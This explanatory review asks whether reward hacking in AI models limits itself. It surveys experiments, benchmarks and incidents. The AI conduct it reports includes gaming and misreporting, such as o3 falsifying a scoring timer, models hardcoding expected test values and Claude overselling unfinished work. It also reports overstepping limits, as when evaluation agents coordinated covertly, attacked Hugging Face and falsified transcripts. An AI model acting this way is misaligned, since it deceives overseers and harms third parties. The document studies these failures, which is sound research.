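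A more promising explanation is how much honest work still earns a reward. In Wu and Tang's experiment, rewriting the tests replaced nearly all honest programming, and Phi-4-mini scored 10.9 points below its clean baseline on a separate set of Python problems. The CHERRL judge always gave some credit for quality, and the medical models that used favoured words or closing phrases stayed within 0.1 of the clean baseline on WritingBench. Khursheed and colleagues' models could also still earn reward for a program that worked. But CHERRL's self-praising medical model could earn the same credit for quality as the other two and fell much further below the baseline, so this can't be the full explanation.

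Model size might matter too. The models with clear losses had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the one with small losses had 20 billion. But the training method might also explain the difference, because Khursheed and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Lin and colleagues found that restricting training in this way preserves old abilities but lowers the reward the model earns. Testing whether size matters would require training small and large models by the same method. Earlier studies of preference training disagree about whether larger models forget less.

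Training length is another possible explanation. None of the CHERRL models had begun to exploit the judge after 50 steps, and one of those runs lasted 631 steps. Kim and colleagues found that fewer updates caused less forgetting in preference training. However, steps are hard to compare across studies, because each step in Khursheed and colleagues' training included 320 attempts, with up to 32 tool uses per attempt. Measuring KL divergence on the same prompts would better show how far each model had moved.

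The tests also measure different skills. GPQA mostly requires a model to choose the right option, so a strange writing style has little effect on its score. WritingBench scores the writing itself, and SWE-bench requires many correct steps in a row. Two equally damaged models could therefore look quite different if one were tested on multiple-choice questions and the other on writing essays or repairing software.

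The comparison within CHERRL avoids most of these problems because the model, the training data and the clean part of the reward stay the same. On the medical data, the extra loss on WritingBench ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 depending on which feature was rewarded. The exploit a model learns can therefore make a large difference, although only repeated runs would show how much of that range is due to chance.

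### Whether weaker models cheated less

Reward hacking would limit itself only if these losses made cheating harder. In CHERRL, the biased reward kept climbing after the clean reward had levelled off or begun to fall. The models scored lower on WritingBench, but adding a favoured word or a line of self-praise takes little writing skill.

The model's ability limited one exploit, the three-part layout. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the favoured words every time, the closing phrases 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part layout only 66% of the time. The layout also spread much more slowly than the other features in training. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

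This limit existed before training, so damage from training can't have caused it. Training didn't tighten it either, since the layout became more common as training went on.

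## Comparing reward hacking across stronger and weaker models

Some experiments find that stronger models hack rewards more than weaker ones, as would be expected if stronger models are better at finding flaws in a reward. Several recent benchmarks find instead that stronger models hack less, or that capability makes no clear difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers held constant when they compared the models.

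### More capable agents under the same flawed reward

In an early systematic comparison, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks, not language models, to act in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a similar-sounding measure, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction. For each flawed reward, they trained networks of very different sizes and scored them on the true reward.

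The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly because networks above a certain size behaved differently from smaller ones.

One of the abrupt cases involved cars merging onto a highway. The agent controlled a few cars, including one on the entry ramp, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks had the car on the ramp merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the much more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

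An invented example shows how stopping a car can raise the average speed while making the average commute longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 900 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 18 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 20 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all 21 to about 19. But if the stopped car is still there when the simulation ends after ten minutes, the average commute is at least 71 seconds. Stopping a car takes little skill, so the larger networks' advantage was probably in discovering the strategy rather than carrying it out.

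In Riverraid, greater skill could increase both the true reward and a flawed one. The true reward was the game's score, while one flawed reward encouraged the agent to keep its plane alive and penalized shooting. Larger networks typically flew better, so they shot less and survived longer. They also passed more checkpoints, which earned points. A few agents, however, found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

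Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. More precise control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic, the agent set social-distancing rules, and the proxy left out the political backlash they could cause. Wider testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy.

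Whether the insulin case counts as a failure depends on whose goals define the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward measures the expected cost to a patient with little money. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment.

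Each of these networks learned a single task from scratch, so the experiments measure skill at the task and at exploiting the reward, not general competence. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a similar comparison with language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in *gridworlds*, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The true reward was a hidden score that the models never received during training.

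In a boat race, the agent earned reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers wanted it to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

In another gridworld, a shortcut crossed a square that carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The hidden score stayed near 0 for the two smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs, with a proxy reward of about 25. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25, with a proxy reward of about 40. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap between the two measures narrowed at the largest size, but these rounded figures give a gap of about 15 for both models. The larger model did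 better on both measures but still took the shortcut. Its training stopped before the results had fully settled, because longer runs cost too much.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the reward hacking to the models' early competence. A language model can read the map and head for the nearest reward immediately, so it settles on the exploit before trying anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Model size may have made little difference because the exploit was easy enough for every size to learn. Policy size also made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

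### Stronger coding agents and hidden tests

Tests of finished models can give a different picture. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is

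gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points when run in the coding agent Claude Code under three methods of searching for a better program. Large gaps were also more common with longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000.

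When every model passes almost all the visible tests, the gap is the share of hidden tests that a model fails. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps therefore mostly means that they write better programs, and it is weak evidence about how often they cheat.

Zhao and colleagues' examples support this reading. In a typical failure, an agent built a database with separate code for each kind of query. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces did not share the information needed to answer a combined query. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, OpenAI's Codex agent was supposed to write a C compiler but produced a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and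 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

The benchmark's ranking of models is also weak because it relies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Zhao and colleagues call MMLU a "coarse proxy" for capability. It does not test whether a model can plan and write a long program, and the best current models score close together on it. When they grouped models by SWE-bench results instead, which are closer to the task, the weaker group again produced fewer genuine solutions.

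### Cheating rates in finished models

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and used software to record each time a model exploited one. The flaws included a file containing the answer, a bug in the game's code, and a file revealing the opponent's private instructions. Each model played sequences of three games, and a sequence counted as hacked if the model used a planted flaw at least once. They measured task competence by how often a model won the games in which it did not hack.

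These are the averages for six of the twelve models:

| Model | Sequences with a hack | Games won without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between skill and hacking is about 0.33. Without Gemma, the weakest player, it drops to about 0.08, so these results show almost no relationship between the two. The measure of skill is also flawed, because if a model hacks mainly when it is about to lose, the games left in its record are the easier ones.

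The gap between the models also depended on the kind of exploit, so a single hacking rate can hide differences between them. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.4, but both models used planted bugs in 28%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows a much wider spread. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Gray Swan recorded only 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, so two models from one company span most of the range.

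The company defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That is a serious failure, but it might result from carelessness as easily as from an attempt to satisfy a scoring system.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 11.4% and 12.6%. With about 475 runs per model, each rate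 has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how often a model cheats.

### Ability, need and inclination

A model's hacking rate depends on at least three things: its skill at exploiting the reward (*ability*), how often it fails to earn the reward by doing the task properly (*need*), and how likely it is to use an exploit once it has found one (*inclination*). More capable models tend to have more ability and less need, so greater capability can raise or lower the hacking rate. Inclination depends heavily on training.

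These distinctions explain much of the apparent conflict between Pan and colleagues' results and the benchmarks. On the highway, stopping the ramp car earned a higher proxy reward than merging well, so greater driving skill did not weaken the incentive to exploit the reward. Training reinforced the exploit in any network that found it, and the networks differed mainly in their ability to find it.

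A model can pass a coding benchmark's tests by writing a program that solves the problem or one that looks up the expected answers in a table. A stronger model has less need of the table because it can solve more of the problems. The models also differ in their tendency to cheat, because their developers trained them on different rewards and made different efforts to discourage cheating. Comparing them does not show how reward hacking would change if one developer made its model more capable and changed nothing else.

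Roth and colleagues separately varied how much models needed to hack and how much ability hacking required. To increase the need, they made games harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle, a word-guessing game, from six to two. Hacking increased as games got harder for most models and games. To make hacking itself harder, they hid the Wordle answer deeper among other files, and finally encrypted it and put the key elsewhere. Hacking then decreased. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the prompt gave the file's location but never when they had to find the file themselves, so their zero rates when hacking was harder aren't evidence that they were unwilling to cheat.

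Changing the instructions comes closer to testing whether models are inclined to hack. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested hacked less often, but the rate did not fall to zero.

The clearest evidence that competence can reduce hacking comes from a training experiment. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov gave a 3-billion-parameter model a set of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The model earned a reward b for answering "derivable", even without a proof, and a reward r for answering "underivable", but only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow, which a program could check.

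When the conclusion does not follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at writing the list. Honesty therefore pays better on average if

pr/b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov compared a model whose p was 0.66 with a more skilled copy of it. They had first trained the copy with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its p to 0.77. They then trained both models with r set to 1.39 times b. This made pr/b 0.92 for the original, so bluffing earned more reward, and 1.07 for the skilled copy, so honesty earned more. After this training, across three runs of each model, the skilled copy gave the honest answer on 78% to 82% of underivable problems, compared with 20% to 47% for the original.

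Both models faced the same reward, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the benchmarks. But skill may not explain the whole difference. In training, a model also learns to answer "derivable" on problems where that is correct, which can lead it to bluff on the others. The skilled copy had already learned to tell many of these problems apart, so training pushed it less toward bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov separated the two effects better with a control experiment. They replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. The expected reward was the same at first, but the model gained nothing by improving its lists. In nine matched pairs with pr/b below 1, five of the models trained with the checker stayed mostly honest or returned to being mostly honest, while all nine trained with the lottery ended up almost always bluffing.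 With the checker, a model could escape bluffing if its skill improved before its honest attempts became too rare. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that a model kept solving easier programming problems honestly even though it could have rewritten the tests.

### When hacking moves to harder tasks

Because need depends on difficulty, a fixed benchmark can make stronger models look safer than they are. A simple model shows how. Suppose a model hacks only on tasks that it cannot solve honestly, and the chances of finding and using an exploit are the same on each of them:

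hacking rate = (1 − honest success rate) × chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it

In this invented example, a weak model finds an exploit 50% of the time and a strong model 90% of the time, and both use 40% of the exploits they find.

| Tasks | Model | Honest success rate | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Weak | 40% | 12.0% |
| Easier | Strong | 90% | 3.6% |
| Harder | Weak | 5% | 19.0% |
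| Harder | Strong | 30% | 25.2% |

The strong model hacks less than a third as often as the weak one on the easier tasks. It hacks more often on the harder tasks, although its inclination to hack is the same. An evaluator who used only the easier tasks would see hacking decline with each new generation of models, even as users gave those models harder work.

One remedy is to compare models on tasks that each can solve honestly about half the time. In this example, the weak model would then hack on 10% of tasks and the strong one on 18%, which reflects the difference in their ability to find exploits. SpecBench is a partial real-world parallel because its largest gaps occurred on the longest programs. But those gaps came mostly from missing or broken features, so they can't show how deliberate cheating changes with difficulty.

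A fixed list of exploits can cause a similar problem. Roth and colleagues' software reliably detects the flaws they planted, but it would miss any new flaw a stronger model discovered. AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, their measured rates could fall while their real rates stay the same or rise.

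### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Counting hacks also leaves open whether a model fails because it consistently pursues the wrong aim or because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by running models on the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

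Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *incoherence*. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or increased with size, though the trend was noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimizing a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger ones learned what to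 minimize sooner than they learned to minimize it reliably.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they believe their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification. They worry that if a reward is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink. Their findings therefore do not conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on a flawed reward.

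Incoherence also can't distinguish occasional cheating from occasional mistakes. Suppose each run is scored only as right or wrong, and a fraction p of runs on a task are wrong. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. A coding agent that games the tests in 10% of its runs and does the job properly in the rest has an incoherence of 90%, even if it uses the same exploit every time. So does an agent that fails in 10% of its runs by making a different mistake each time. Most of the hacking rates that Roth and colleagues and AISI measured are low enough for this to matter.

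### How a loss of skill could affect hacking

If strong models hack less than weak ones on a benchmark, they may simply have less need to hack or be less inclined to, so the difference is not evidence that hacking limits itself.

If training on a flawed reward damaged a model generally, the model could hack more because it would need exploits more often, unless the damage reduced its exploit skill much more than its ordinary skill. Suppose the strong model from the invented example now solves 70% of the easier tasks instead of 90%, and finds exploits 80% of the time instead of 90%. Its hacking rate rises from 3.6% to 9.6%, because the share of tasks it can't solve legitimately triples. The rate would return to 3.6% only if the damage cut its chance of finding an exploit to 30%.

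Bottman and Oblomkov's results show a similar danger in training. When a model succeeds too rarely for honest attempts to earn more reward than bluffing, it makes fewer of them, which gives it less chance to improve. The bluffing models still represented the difference between derivable and underivable problems, even though they now called almost all of them derivable. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of problem apart. In the ten runs from that model that ended in bluffing, the classifier still gave a random derivable problem a higher score than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The classifier does not test whether the models could still write a correct list, which is the skill they would need for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing again.

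## Reward hacking in systems in use or near release

Most of the controlled training experiments used small models and simple reward flaws. Reports on commercial systems cover far more capable models, and they can show that a model with strong general abilities also tends to exploit its scoring. They can't show how common this tendency is, because investigators look hardest where they expect problems and write about the failures they notice. They also can't show its cause, because no developer has published a clean baseline for such a model.

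### A leading model that falsified its own timing

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, had evaluated early versions over 15 days, and OpenAI summarized the results in o3's system card, the safety document released with it. METR found that o3 was more capable than any other public model and exceeded the trend projected from earlier models. It also found that o3 tried to reward hack in roughly 1% of task attempts.

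The rate was much higher on some tasks. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs of that task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring program, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) reproduces METR's description of a reward hacking attempt by o3. The scoring program first ran a reference solution, and o3 wrote code that copied that solution's output instead of computing its own. In a code comment, o3 called this a "cheating route". The first version crashed because of a bug, but o3 used ordinary programming skill to find and fix it on the next try, which made the exploit work. It eventually moved on to falsifying the timer.

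METR mainly measured capability by the length of task a model completes half the time, about an hour and a half for o3. It scored successful hacks as zero, so the cheating it detected did not inflate that figure.

The same essay describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, doing good work and cheating within a single task. Anthropic asked it to speed up a training script, and it made the script seven times faster. When further changes caused some tests to fail, it wrote the expected values into the code. It cheated after its honest attempts had stopped working, so the cheating looks more like a response to being stuck than a sign of lost skill.

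The "cheating route" comment suggests that o3 could recognize its approach as illegitimate, as does a small replication. METR had found that o3 hacked heavily on a task that involved speeding up model training. A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the test, and o3 cheated in all 10 runs. Telling it that it had to train a model and couldn't copy the reference one made no difference. Warning it that any cheating attempt would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 in 10.

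A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although another language model decided which runs counted as cheating. The seven other runs looked like genuine attempts, so o3 could still try to do the task properly. But the warning also implied that cheating would earn nothing, so the warning may have changed the model's incentives more than its understanding of the rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

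A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained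 access to some of its private data.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that they couldn't do. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents given these impossible tasks were usually the first to look for ways to cheat. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task. They had read a paper about the benchmark, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof and reject it. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

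As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not installed that check. The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the proofs they already had, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

The agents showed skill despite this mistake. They divided up the work, built shared tools and reached results that the investigators thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

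Because their tasks were impossible, the agents could succeed only through an exploit, and they were also inclined to use one. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. That percentage is weak evidence about the models in general, because these agents had already found the board and were reading messages from others who wanted help. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% used the board, but others may have cheated without it.

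OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude several questions from the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could not run this model themselves, and OpenAI withheld some details of its training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the teamwork, but the investigators did not pursue this.

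The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of them. There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind 5% of the agents, to analyse it. They found errors in its analysis, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

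The incident is strong evidence that very capable models can cheat with great skill, but it does not show whether training on flawed rewards increases or reduces that skill. These runs were evaluations, which normally leave a model's weights unchanged, so the cheating itself could not have damaged the model.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had described more mundane failures in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing mainly on experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks with no simple test of success, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without clearly saying so.

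In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach", which made the unfinished work sound intentional.

Some of these failures look like misdirected ability. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. In another project, models built a set of multi-step questions, some of which gave away part of the answer. The model presented a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. Asking directly works like the prompting tests used to distinguish unused abilities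 from lost ones, and here it showed that the model could recognize the flaw but hadn't reported it.

However, recognizing that work is unfinished is easier than finishing it. Greenblatt tried checklists, stricter instructions and separate AI reviewers, and estimates that a combination of prompting and review solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. The models also relaxed difficult requirements, sometimes apparently because they hadn't understood them. Greenblatt says it is unclear in many of the examples how much of the failure came from a lack of ability.

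The models need not have lost any ability for this to happen. Greenblatt suspects that developers grade hard-to-check work poorly during training and so reward answers that merely look complete. A model trained this way could improve at the work while improving even faster at making it look good, which is how Greenblatt describes the recent trend. Greenblatt also guesses that extra training on hard-to-grade tasks made the Opus models better at those tasks overall but made their behaviour more adversarial. To detect a loss of ability, experts would have to judge the model's work on the same hard-to-check tasks before and after training.

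These observations come from one expert doing unusual work. Greenblatt often gives models tasks near the limit of their abilities and leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time, and expects fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. Opus 4.6 cheated more than Opus 4.5, and well over half the time on some kinds of task. But Greenblatt had also switched to tasks that made cheating more likely, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the newer model was more inclined to cheat.

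METR (2026) found a similar mix of strength and weakness in Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR did not attribute these choices to reward hacking, and weak research judgment would explain them equally well.

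### Whether heavy training crowds out other dispositions

After the Hugging Face incident, some commentators argued that developers were using too much reinforcement learning. Before this training, a model has a range of dispositions learned from human writing, including some that discourage cheating. Developers then train it on tasks that it almost always fails, because those tasks teach it the most. The commentators argued that only dispositions that help the model pass survive such intense pressure. They proposed using easier tasks, which the model might pass once in four attempts instead of once in 64.

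A calculation gives the proposal some support. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts pass by exploiting a flaw in the checker. If another 1 in 64 pass by solving the task, exploits make up 39% of the rewarded attempts. If 1 in 4 pass by solving it, exploits make up about 4%. Training on the harder tasks would therefore reinforce cheating much more, even if it crowded out nothing else. This fits Wu and Tang's experiment, in which easier problems kept one of two models from cheating. But harder tasks would not reinforce cheating in this way if the checker had no flaw, so the calculation supports fixing the checker at least as much as reducing the training.

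One objection is that the relentlessness that leads models to cheat is also useful, and few customers would want to lose it. For example, when a user asked a model how a feature of a video game worked, the model found no explanation online, so it located the game's source code and worked out the answer.

Another objection is that nobody has measured the trade-off between capability and misbehaviour. If an easy task added a tenth as much capability as a hard one but only a hundredth as much misbehaviour, training on ten times as many easy tasks would produce the same capability with a tenth of the misbehaviour. With other ratios, easier tasks might not reduce misbehaviour, and they would still require much more computing power.

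Changing the reward may also help, without reducing training. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the company changed how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also changed the pretraining data, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from better grading.

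Even if heavy training does crowd out a model's other inclinations, that is no reason to expect the model to lose the abilities that make its cheating effective.

### When developers intervene

Training experiments show little sign that reward hacking damages a model enough to limit further hacking, but developers could still limit it. A model that cheats or misreports its work is a worse product, so its developer has a commercial reason to correct or withhold it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* adds that hacking interferes with further reinforcement learning, which gives developers a second reason to address it.

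In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The company withdrew the update within days and said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Flattery can earn approval for a single answer while making the model less useful over time, so the proxy reward did not match the true one.

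In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

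Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. It seems to have been more capable than its predecessor but worse behaved, although these reports don't establish that a flawed reward caused the misconduct. But a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had one of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests.

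The Hugging Face incident slowed development more directly. In an account of Astra's development, OpenAI writes that it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident to improve security and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. Misbehaviour delayed the growth of the models' abilities in this case, but only because people at the company decided to pause training.

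### What developers don't see

This kind of limit applies only to behaviour that developers notice. In April 2026 Greenblatt expected commercial pressure to get the obvious problems fixed fairly quickly, and gave a 70% chance that those seen on comparable tasks would be greatly reduced within a year. Greenblatt was more sceptical about fixing problems in work that even experts struggle to judge, where neither customers nor developers can easily tell that anything is wrong.

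Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and its developer's tests can detect 80 of those cases. The developer retrains the model, which eliminates 90% of the detectable cheating and none of the rest. The tests now detect 8 cases, but the model still cheats on 28 tasks. The share of cheating that the tests miss has risen from 20% to 71%.

Retraining might also reduce the hidden cheating, if the model learns to be more honest in general. But it could teach the model to avoid only the kinds of cheating that tests detect. Greenblatt points out that developers also choose between training methods according to how well the resulting models behave. This could favour a method that still teaches a model to exploit its rewards in training, as long as the model behaves well when people are likely to notice.

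Developers don't always eliminate the cheating they see. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview hacked about 20% of the impossible tasks in one of Anthropic's tests, despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models hacked at similar rates, even though Anthropic was presumably trying to lower them.

The harm that undetected misbehaviour could do depends partly on the models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and because severe misalignment running through all their behaviour would very likely have been noticed.

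METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

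Limited capability is therefore already reducing the risk, but this does not mean that reward hacking limits itself, because the review does not attribute the models' limits to training on flawed rewards. Its conclusion is also about what the models could do at the time, and those limits are weakening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. As capabilities grow, the case for low risk will have to rest more on safeguards and alignment, the parts of Anthropic's argument that METR found less convincing.
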